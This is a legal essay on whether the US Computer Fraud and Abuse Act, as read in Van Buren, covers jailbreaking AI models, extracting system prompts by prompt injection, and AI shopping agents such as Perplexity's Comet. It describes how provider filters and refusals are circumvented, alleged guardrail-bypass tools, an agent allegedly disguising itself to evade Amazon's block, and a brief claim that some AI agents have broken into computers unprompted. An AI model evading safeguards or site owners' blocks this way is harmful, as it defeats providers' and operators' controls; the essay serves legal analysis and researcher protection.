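# The Van Buren "gates-up-or-down" test and computer-crime liability for jailbreaking and AI agents

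## The statute and the Supreme Court's gates test

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal law against computer hacking in the United States. It carries prison terms and lets some victims sue. Most of its offences depend on whether a person had authorization to use a computer, but Congress never defined "authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States*, 593 U.S. 374 (2021), the Supreme Court closely examined the requirement for the first time and called it a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot get into a computer, or into a given part of one. Lawyers now have to apply that test to newer conduct. People "jailbreak" AI models by writing prompts that get a model to produce what its provider meant it to refuse. They also send AI agents, software that browses or buys on a user's behalf, to websites whose owners object. Some AI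 agents have broken into computers without any person directing them to.

### What the statute prohibits

Congress passed the first version of the statute in 1984, a year after the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally gets into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) recounts that this version covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial information. Later amendments extended the law to any "protected computer", which includes every computer "used in or affecting" interstate commerce or communication. Courts take that to mean any computer connected to the internet, so web servers qualify, and fitness trackers very probably do too.

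Prosecutors charge § 1030(a)(2) more often than any other part of § 1030, and its broadest branch is (a)(2)(C). A person commits that offence by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtaining information from a protected computer. Courts count merely reading data on a screen as obtaining it. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended the unauthorized access, but not that the defendant intended to defraud anyone or to use the information in any particular way.

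Section 1030(a)(5) creates three offences for harming computers. The prison terms below are the maximums for a first offence without aggravating results such as injury or death.

| Provision | Conduct | Harm, and the state of mind toward it | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command | Damage caused intentionally and without authorization | 10 years |
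| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Damage caused recklessly | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization | Damage and loss, with no state of mind required | 1 year |

Offence (A) requires the damage, rather than the access, to be unauthorized, so an employee authorized to use the network can commit it by sending a command meant to wipe the network. Offences (B) and (C) require access "without authorization" and omit "exceeds authorized access", so they do not cover an insider who only opens a folder that is closed to them.

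"Damage" means any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of information, including data, programs and whole systems. It does not require a virus or deleted files. One appeals court found damage where thousands of phone calls and emails had left a company less able to use its own systems. "Loss" means "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost and other costs incurred because service was interrupted. Berris reports that courts disagree about whether loss requires an interruption of service. The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits accept the cost of investigating an intrusion without one, while some district courts have required it.

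Under § 1030(g), a person who suffers damage or loss may sue for compensation and an injunction, but only if the conduct involved one of several listed factors, such as physical injury or a threat to public health or safety. Most plaintiffs rely on another factor, loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, calls that threshold "laughably microscopic" for a giant platform and argues that Congress should raise it for the largest companies.

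### The police sergeant and the licence plate

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia. A local man, secretly working with the FBI, offered him around $5,000 to look up a licence plate and find out whether its owner was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search in a state law-enforcement database, using his own valid credentials. His department had trained him to use the database only for police work, so he knew he was breaking the department's rules. A jury convicted him under § 1030(a)(2), the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction.

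Van Buren would probably have won his appeal in the Second, Fourth or Ninth Circuit, which read "exceeds authorized access" more narrowly than the Eleventh did. The First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held that people could exceed authorized access by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Eleventh had already upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who looked up personal records for private reasons. In a Fourth Circuit case, an employee downloaded his company's confidential files before resigning and then used them in a pitch for a competitor. The court found no violation because he had permission to open the files when he took them.

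On June 3, 2021, the Supreme Court adopted the narrower view and reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority.

### How the majority reasoned

Nobody disputed that Van Buren was authorized to use the database, so he could be guilty only if he had exceeded that authorization. Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer with authorization and using that access to obtain or alter information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter", and much of the case depended on what "so" meant.

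The government took "so" to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance". Van Buren was entitled to obtain plate records for police work but not for cash, so this reading was enough to convict him. Van Buren argued that "so" refers to the method the definition has just described, using a computer one is authorized to access. On that reading, his reasons were irrelevant if he could properly retrieve the record by computer. The majority found this more plausible. The government's reading would count any limit on circumstances found in "a state statute, a private agreement, or anywhere else".

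As Ohm explains the majority's reasoning, the word "so" still has a purpose if Van Buren was right, because it rules out a defense. An insider who copies a file from a closed folder cannot argue that he had a right to the same information on paper.

The majority then turned to "access", which in computing means entering a system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. A person therefore exceeds authorized access by entering a part of the system where they have no access privileges, regardless of what they intend to do with the information afterwards.

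This let the majority treat both halves of the offence alike. "Without authorization" covers outsiders, who have no permission to use the computer at all, and "exceeds authorized access" covers insiders who go into an area closed to them. In each case the question is whether a gate was up or down. The government's approach was inconsistent because it ignored a rule against personal use when asking whether someone was on a computer without authorization, then relied on the same kind of rule when asking whether someone had exceeded authorized access. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, notes that some of the gates language comes from the Court's description of Van Buren's argument. Because the Court adopted that argument as the best reading of the statute, Kerr treats the language as the Court's own, and lower courts have done the same.

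The majority also drew support from the definitions of damage and loss. Barrett wrote that both focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, of the kind hackers cause. They fit poorly when someone misuses information they had permission to see, and Van Buren's search had corrupted nothing. The Court used this argument to interpret (a)(2), not to decide what a civil plaintiff must prove, although defendants in civil suits can obviously cite it. The majority also considered that the 1984 text had expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, and that Congress removed that wording in 1986.

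Finally, the majority said the consequences of the government's reading confirmed the conclusion it had already drawn from the text. Barrett wrote that this reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". An employee who reads the news on a work computer would be a criminal if the employer allowed only business use, and so might anyone who embellished a dating profile against the site's terms. Guilt could also depend on drafting, because an employer can phrase much the same rule as a limit on access or on use.

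### The dissent, and a worked example

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. His best argument rests on the word "entitled". A person entitled to something has a right to it, and such rights normally depend on the circumstances. Thomas gave the example, quoted in the ABA Journal, of a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it "but he cannot take it for a joyride". Similarly, he argued, someone who is allowed onto land for one purpose but uses the entry for another is a trespasser. This is hard to fault as a point about property and ordinary English. The majority replied that Congress had defined "exceeds authorized access", and that the Court had to apply that definition, whatever the phrase might mean in everyday speech.

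For example, an accounts clerk might use their own login to open a folder of invoices and copy them to sell to a competitor. The employer can fire the clerk, and prosecutors can consider trade secret or wire fraud charges, but the clerk has not violated § 1030(a)(2) because the folder was open to them. If the same clerk later uses a manager's password without permission to look inside a payroll folder that the clerk's own account cannot open, the gate is down and the clerk has exceeded authorized access, even if the motive was idle curiosity.

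### What counts as a gate

If the payroll folder instead has no password, and the clerk is barred from it only by a rule in the staff handbook, *Van Buren* does not settle the case. In footnote 8, the majority declined to say whether the test depends only on technological, or "code-based", limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies".

The footnote puzzled many readers because the government had lost a case that relied on a workplace policy. The Congressional Research Service, in its paper *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), offers one way to make sense of it, which is to separate rules about purpose from rules about place. Van Buren's department let him into the database and restricted his reasons for using it, whereas the handbook closes an area outright. On this view, an employee could in theory break the law by playing solitaire if company policy put the whole games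 folder off limits. The Congressional Research Service also notes that this fits poorly with the rest of the opinion, which discusses hacking and warns against criminalizing everyday computer use. Footnote 9 also weighs against this reading, because there the majority linked its interpretation to the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords, a provision concerned with authentication, or checking whether a user's credentials allow access.

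Kerr (2016) proposed authentication as the test five years before the decision, in *Norms of Computer Trespass*. Trespass statutes rarely explain what trespass is, he notes, and people understand it through shared norms about different kinds of space. A stranger may walk through the unlocked door of a flower shop during business hours, but not into a private house or a back room of the shop marked "Employees Only". Kerr argues that authorization to use a computer rests on similar norms, but online norms are still unsettled, so judges have to choose sensible ones. He recommends treating access as unauthorized when the owner requires authentication and the person getting in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. The open web is like the shop. Hidden addresses and blocks on a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) are "speed bumps" that inconvenience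 visitors but don't bar entry.

This also weakens Thomas's comparison with land. What counts as an invasion depends on the place, so physical trespass law has no single rule about visitors with bad motives that courts could apply directly to computers.

Ohm would let some written notices count as gates. He expects terms of service to fail, partly because the terms in past cases all restricted how or why people used a site and never declared a particular file or folder closed. He also thinks a gate has to be visible, which rules out a sentence buried in a contract nobody reads. (Since 2022, Justice Department charging policy has steered prosecutors away from cases based on terms of service alone.) He would accept a cease-and-desist letter because it plainly tells a known person to stay out, and he sees no reason in the statute to give legal force to ten hours of programming but not to ten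 hours of legal work. However, he thinks the letter should rest on some legal ground other than the CFAA itself, because otherwise a company could make any unwelcome visitor a potential defendant just by sending one.

Zhao (2022), in *Gates of Computer Trespass*, goes furthest in the other direction. Zhao objects that the Court never defined a gate and proposes a "double-door" test, under which a defendant must both circumvent a code-based barrier and lack authentication. Cease-and-desist letters about public pages would then have no effect. Security researchers whom a company has invited to look for flaws would not be liable, because the invitation would count as authentication. The test is weakest on passwords. Because the first door requires some technical manipulation, guessing a password with software would be a crime but borrowing or buying one would not, so the clerk who used the manager's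 password would not be liable. That result is hard to reconcile with footnote 9, or with a statute that separately punishes the sale of passwords.

The leading lower-court case is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, a data analytics company, used automated software to copy ("scrape") profiles that LinkedIn users had made public. LinkedIn tried to block hiQ with technical measures and sent it a cease-and-desist letter citing the CFAA, and hiQ sued. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same result.

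Berris sets out the court's reasoning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. Some computers are open to the general public and need no authorization. Others require authorization, which the owner either has or has not granted. Only when the owner has not granted it can a person be "without authorization". A public web page belongs in the open category, and the computer hosting it "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", so LinkedIn's letter could not make access unauthorized. The court distinguished its earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where a similar letter did have that effect, because the data there sat behind a login. The *hiQ* ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges asked only whether hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA and did not finally decide the company's liability.

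A federal court in California has since extended the reasoning, holding that visiting a site open to all without a login is not access "without authorization", even when the owner uses technical measures to block particular users. Courts in Utah have been less favorable to defendants. One held that a jury could find access unauthorized when someone guessed the addresses of unprotected pages with obviously sensitive contents. Another accepted that a visitor who ignored the terms of service and several cease-and-desist letters could be without authorization.

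An earlier appeal also involved guessed web addresses. Andrew Auernheimer was convicted after a script collected some 114,000 customer email addresses from AT&T's website. In 2014 the Third Circuit threw out his conviction because the government had tried him in the wrong place. The court did not decide whether he had violated the CFAA.

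## Does jailbreaking a model exceed authorized access?

Most people who jailbreak a model have a valid login and use an interface that the provider has opened to them. Because they have permission to use the system, they can violate § 1030(a)(2) only by obtaining information from an area that is closed to them. It is unclear whether a model has any such areas.

Providers restrict a model's output at several points. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) describes a typical arrangement. A filter blocks prompts that the provider does not want answered. Software then adds a "system prompt" to the user's prompt, giving the model instructions in ordinary English that the user normally cannot see. The model writes an answer, and a second filter checks it before it reaches the user. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, which changes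 the model itself rather than adding a separate check.

These restrictions resemble gates to different degrees. A filter is a program that lets text through or blocks it. A system prompt is more like a manager's instructions to staff, and a trained refusal is a tendency of the same model that produces the permitted answers. Ordinarily, they all apply to every customer alike, without checking identity.

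### The case for liability

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that jailbreaking can already violate the CFAA. He made the case briefly in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) and developed it in *Hacking Generative AI* (2025). He reads *Van Buren* as a test about code. In his view, every generative AI system has code that separates permitted from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly gets around that code has passed a closed gate.

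Kilovaty compares jailbreaking with SQL injection, an attack on websites that store their data in a database. The attacker adds database commands to an ordinary web request, and a badly configured server runs them. This lets the attacker read, change or delete records that the site's owner never meant to publish. Lawyers broadly accept that SQL injection is illegal. Kilovaty argues that a jailbreak is similar because it also uses crafted input to make a system do something that its code normally prevents.

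The statute also requires the person to obtain information. Kilovaty thinks generated text qualifies, and that it makes little difference whether the text was already stored or the model wrote it in response to the prompt. He also argues that a prompt's wording can reveal intent. In his example, a model refused when researchers asked for a social media post encouraging drunk driving. It wrote the post after they changed the prompt in a way that had no purpose except to get around the refusal.

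Kilovaty would reserve prosecution for serious cases, such as people who generate malicious code, deepfake pornography or child sexual abuse material. The statute offers little basis for drawing that line. He notes that an (a)(2) violation can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, but the monetary value of information is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The gates test doesn't distinguish between dangerous and harmless information either. If getting around a content filter is the offence, someone who gets a model to write a crude limerick has also committed it, and must rely on prosecutors not to bring charges. The majority in *Van Buren* worried about a similar result.

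Kilovaty also questions his own argument, using Kerr's distinction between "real barriers" and "speed bumps". He asks how effective a content restriction must be to count as a real barrier, and concedes that the law may need a new approach to authorization, based more on the user's state of mind and the content generated.

A more serious problem is that Kerr's distinction does not depend on how well a barrier works. *Norms of Computer Trespass* explains that he once favored a test based on code-based restrictions but gave it up as too vague and replaced it with one based on authentication. Under the new test, even a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, is only a speed bump, although he calls it a close case. A content filter is a little more like a wall, because the provider doesn't want anyone to have the forbidden answer, whereas a CAPTCHA admits anyone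 who solves it. But the filter doesn't authenticate anyone. Kerr considers SQL injection illegal because it exploits a security flaw to reach a private database behind the public pages. The comparison to SQL injection therefore helps Kilovaty only if a jailbreak also reaches something private behind the prompt box.

### What counts as an "area" of a model

Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two answers to that problem. Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a part of the computer that the user's permission doesn't cover. On this reading, a jailbreaker doesn't enter any such part, because the prompt goes into the same box as any other prompt and the answer comes back the same way. Albert and colleagues compare the jailbreaker to a thief who, speaking through a closed door, tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. The thief may have broken some other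 law, but he hasn't entered the house.

Elsewhere, the Court wrote that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information "located in particular areas of the computer" that are off limits to them. That wording does not require the person to enter the area. If a safety filter is enough to put information off limits, someone who gets the information past the filter could be liable. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

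Even on this reading, the information must be *located* in the closed area. The Court's examples were files, folders and databases, which hold their contents before anyone asks for them. A new answer does not exist until the model writes it. Kilovaty's point about generated text shows at most that the answer is information, not that it was located in a closed area.

A prosecutor could reply that the model's weights (the numbers set during training) contained the dangerous knowledge all along. However, the model uses the same weights to produce the answers the provider sells, so customers already have permission to draw on them. The prosecutor would have a better argument about the output filter, because a finished answer may sit briefly on the provider's server before the filter checks it. But it would be strange for criminal guilt to depend on that moment. Courts also apply the rule of lenity,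 reading real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

Albert and colleagues suggest that liability would widen if a model turned out to be just a powerful database with no separate areas. Liability seems more likely to narrow, since a user allowed into a system with only one area has no closed area to reach.

Before *Van Buren*, the same three researchers, writing with the security expert Bruce Schneier, had seen less risk for paying customers. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considered a customer who sends a machine-learning service queries designed to make it give wrong answers. They found no violation under the narrow reading of the CFAA, because the customer tricks the system without bypassing an access barrier. They reached much the same view of a customer who copies a model by studying its answers.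 They also correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading. The three researchers' later caution makes some sense, since a content filter looks more like a barrier than anything in the 2020 example.

A speaker in Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* recalls an older case in which a gambler found that pressing certain buttons on a slot machine in sequence made a win more likely. The casino called this breaking in, but the court disagreed because the gambler had not bypassed a security protocol.

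### Four cases

The table applies the gates test to four people who use a model that requires an account.

| What the person does | Likely result under (a)(2) | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with stolen credentials | Violation: access without authorization | Very little; the content of the prompts is irrelevant |
| Uses their own account to get an answer the model should have refused | Probably no violation | A court could treat a filter as a gate and a new answer as information located behind it |
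| Uses their own account to extract the system prompt or private training data | Uncertain | Whether a court requires entry into a closed area, or only obtaining what it holds |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Depends on what the ban told them | Repeated bans, or a clear message never to return |

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is an example of the first case. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to access AI services. In a proposed amended complaint, Microsoft also accuses the defendants of developing tools to bypass safety guardrails and of making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The stolen credentials make the CFAA claim much easier, because Microsoft can prove unauthorized access without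 persuading a court that a guardrail is a gate. Early in the case, Microsoft seized a web domain and got faster access to evidence, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. Neither step required a court to decide how the CFAA applies to jailbreaks.

Extracting a system prompt or training data is harder to judge than an ordinary jailbreak because the information existed before the user asked for it. A system prompt is stored text that the provider keeps from users, much like a file in a closed folder. Training data is a less certain case because a model may reproduce a memorized passage, but the passage is spread through the weights and not stored as a file. In both cases the user types into a text box that they are allowed to use, so a court that required entry into a closed part of the system would find no violation.

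OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, brought three lawsuits in 2025 that could have tested the point. In the first complaint, OpenEvidence (2025) accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder of using "dozens" of prompt injection attacks to extract proprietary information. It also alleged that they had used the platform under false pretenses, which could support an argument that they never had valid permission. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2025) and, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*, accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretenses. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer said it was well established that both trade secret law and the CFAA protect underlying computer code. But while trade secret law can protect the code itself, the CFAA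 applies only if someone gained access to a computer improperly.

None of the three suits reached a final judgment. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled with Veracity Health soon afterwards (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and with Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). No appellate court seems to have decided whether an account holder violates the CFAA by jailbreaking a model.

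For banned users, Kerr would ask what message the ban reasonably conveyed. If it meant "don't do that", the person may open another account and behave properly, but if it meant "go away and never come back", a new account is unauthorized. He applies this to Aaron Swartz, an activist who downloaded a huge number of academic articles through guest accounts at MIT. According to the indictment, administrators blocked one account after another, and Swartz then connected his laptop directly to the network in a basement closet. Kerr concludes that Swartz's access was unauthorized by then. Swartz died before trial, so no jury decided the question. Someone banned in the second sense has no permission to use the system, so returning also exposes them to the two offences in (a)(5) that apply only to access without authorization.

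### Terms of service

Providers can also point to their contracts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that, in March 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaks and similar testing. When OpenAI asked a court that year to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, it accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use. Because OpenAI made the accusation while defending itself against a copyright claim, the court did not have to decide whether such prompts violate the CFAA.

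*Van Buren* left open whether a contract can close a gate, but a ban on jailbreaking is unlikely to do so. It restricts how customers use a prompt box that is open to them, much as Van Buren's department restricted how he used its database. A term that puts the system prompt itself off limits would come closer to closing a gate. Under Kerr's approach, breaking the terms gives a provider grounds to close an account, but the customer keeps permission until the provider closes it. The provider may still have a claim for breach of contract.

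Some people avoid the access problem by downloading a model's weights and jailbreaking it on their own computer. They might breach the model's license, but they access only their own computer.

### Damage and free speech

Section 1030(a)(5)(A), the offence of intentionally causing damage, applies to people with valid accounts and does not depend on which areas of a computer they may access. A prompt could well be the kind of transmission it covers, since one court described a program, information, code or command as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

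Damage is much harder to prove. Courts generally hold that disclosing confidential information is not damage, because the data and the system still work as before. A jailbreak that only produces text, or even reveals the system prompt, would therefore fall outside (a)(5)(A). Albert and colleagues think a prompt could cause damage if it took the service down, or corrupted the model so that it gave other customers false or biased answers. Even then, the prosecution would have to show that the prompt caused the outage or corruption, which could be difficult because models sometimes behave in ways their developers neither intended nor expected.

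Albert and colleagues also suggest that a provider's response costs alone could support liability under (a)(5)(C) if the user had no authorization. They describe that offence as requiring damage *or* loss, but the statute requires both, so a leaked system prompt would not be enough, however much the provider spent responding to it.

They also consider a First Amendment defence. Courts have held that the amendment protects source code as speech, although the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. A prompt in plain English looks even more like speech. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to use (a)(5)(A) against MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk itself would be a "transmission". The judge suggested at a hearing that this reading was too broad, but the case settled before he wrote an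 opinion.

The comparison is of limited help to jailbreakers because the students planned to address people, whereas a jailbreaker sends instructions to a machine to make it act. Albert and colleagues accept that a court could therefore treat a prompt as functional, and that free speech challenges to the CFAA have had little success. The free speech argument is more likely to persuade a judge to read (a)(5)(A) narrowly than to strike any of it down.

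### Researchers who jailbreak models to test them

Many people jailbreak models to find flaws before criminals do. Good motives are no defence under (a)(2), so researchers have relied on a charging policy that the Justice Department announced on May 19, 2022. It directs prosecutors to decline cases against people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, while trying to avoid harm. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) explains that the department also said it would not prosecute people solely for exceeding contractual authorization.

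The Department of Justice's policy may not cover all jailbreak research. Someone who tests whether a model will produce hate speech is not obviously looking for a "security flaw", and Longpre and colleagues had to broaden the department's definition to include other kinds of safety research. The policy is also easy to change, because it is an instruction to prosecutors, not a law. The department now keeps the announcement in a web archive with a warning that it may be outdated, but this does not mean the department has withdrawn the policy. The rules are in § 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). Researchers should check the current text before relying on it.

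The policy also does not stop a company from suing, as WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) points out. The company would usually need at least $5,000 of loss, and it might try to count staff time spent responding to a researcher's report. It would have a weaker claim for the cost of fixing the flaw, because the statute covers the cost of restoring a system to its condition before the offence, and the flaw was already there.

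Researchers also risk losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions over public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. A researcher who opens another account after a suspension may then face the same CFAA problem as a banned user.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The rules would require researchers to report what they find promptly, protect other people's data and usually keep the details private for up to 90 days. The second is a technical safe harbor, under which the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer a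 transparent appeal if it did. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. More than 350 other researchers and experts later signed an open letter calling for similar protection.

Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still somewhat unclear.

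Proponents of a company safe harbor say it would protect researchers only from civil liability, but that may understate its effect under the CFAA. A promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors, but their proposed commitment also states that the company considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA. Someone who has the owner's permission in advance, and stays within it, does not commit an offence under subsection (a)(2). That permission would not protect a researcher who generated images that are illegal to create.

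## AI agents that use websites for their users: who accesses, and who can permit it

An owner's advance permission protects a researcher, but a customer's account on a website involves two parties who might give permission, the customer and the company that runs the site, and they may disagree. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected to the agent, although Perplexity's users wanted it there, and sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. A trial judge issued an order in Amazon's favor in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted it in August because it found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

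### One request through Comet

Like Google Chrome, Comet runs on the user's computer, and its agent, the Assistant, is optional. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) explains how Comet works. Part of the explanation comes from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. When a user who has logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy printer paper, the process is roughly as follows.

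| Step | What happens | Who contacts whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user types the request into Comet | Nobody yet |
| 2 | Comet asks for a page and Amazon sends it | The user's computer contacts Amazon |
| 3 | The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it off for analysis | The user's computer contacts Perplexity |
| 4 | Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next | Perplexity replies to the user's computer |
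| 5 | Comet carries them out, for example by clicking on a product | The user's computer contacts Amazon |

Only the user's computer contacts Amazon, as both companies said on appeal. But the Assistant depends on Perplexity's servers for instructions on navigating the site.

Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Much of the dispute concerned the "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself there, which would have let Amazon block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that the Assistant sent the same string as Chrome and so looked like a human shopper. Amazon also alleges that it added a technical barrier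 in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around it within 24 hours. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string to escape the block.

In a cease-and-desist letter sent on October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also said the Assistant made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. In its complaint, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

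### The March injunction

Judge Maxine Chesney, who had earlier indicated that she found the case close, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

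In brief written reasons, the judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and that it obtained private account information, which went to Perplexity's servers. On loss, she accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, including the cost of many hours of staff time on tools to block Comet and detect it in future.

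Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the decision a "shockingly poor effort" to deal with how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The order does have a large gap, because Chesney asked whose permission counted but assumed that Perplexity, not its user, was accessing Amazon. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold about a week later and heard the appeal in June.

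### Why the Ninth Circuit disagreed

The panel's opinion, dated August 4, 2026, begins with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool. The term can still cover Perplexity, because the definition he cites includes companies. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon.

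Under *Van Buren*, access means entry. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it, and the panel held that doing this did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user entered the servers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had compared this to shopping on Amazon with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed Amazon.

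Amazon responded to the Safari comparison by pointing out that Safari shows people the pages they ask for, while the Assistant navigates a shop by itself. Once the user has asked for printer paper, Perplexity's servers direct what happens inside the account. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that a company whose servers direct the agent should be responsible for what the agent does.

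Amazon also relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. During a promotion, it caused Facebook messages to be sent to its users' friends. The users had agreed to this, but the court still held Power liable for continuing after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon argued that if Power was responsible for messages its users had approved, Perplexity should be responsible for purchases its users had requested.

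The panel answered that the *Power Ventures* judges had assumed access without discussing it and focused their analysis on authorization. That is a fair way to limit the precedent, though Smith conceded that the earlier opinion "implied that Power accessed Facebook's servers".

He didn't accept Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), as a perfect match either. In that case, a California district court considered a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to users during normal browsing. The court found that the extension did not actively communicate with Meta's servers, and relied on the rule of lenity in declining to extend the CFAA to it. The Assistant differs from that extension because it also decides where to go next.

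The panel can't have meant that access depends only on which machine sends the request. A hacker who sends commands through a stranger's infected laptop has surely entered the target's computer, even though only the laptop contacted it. Smith left room for such cases by declining to decide whether Perplexity could, on other facts, control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry". Perplexity presumably differs from the hacker because Comet's user asked for printer paper, while the laptop's owner asked for nothing. But the panel did not say how much control over an agent would mean that the developer itself accesses the website, which matters to developers of more independent agents.

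The panel also relied on the rule of lenity. Smith wrote that even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it would be novel and far from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking. It could also expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for conspiring with Perplexity or aiding it. The Court in *Van Buren* had a similar concern about employees who read the news at work. The concern about shoppers has some force, but those who did not know that Amazon objected would be hard to convict, because conspiracy and aiding generally both require some knowledge of what one is helping with.

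Amazon lost on the California claim for the same reason. The state law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. The panel also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Shoppers who got a poor delivery option might blame the Assistant they had chosen to use, and only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

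EFF had argued for this result, as had the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Trade groups for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, which suggests that many businesses have a stake in who may send software to a website.

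### What the panel did not decide

The panel decided the appeal on access alone and never asked whether a gate was up or down. It left several other questions open:

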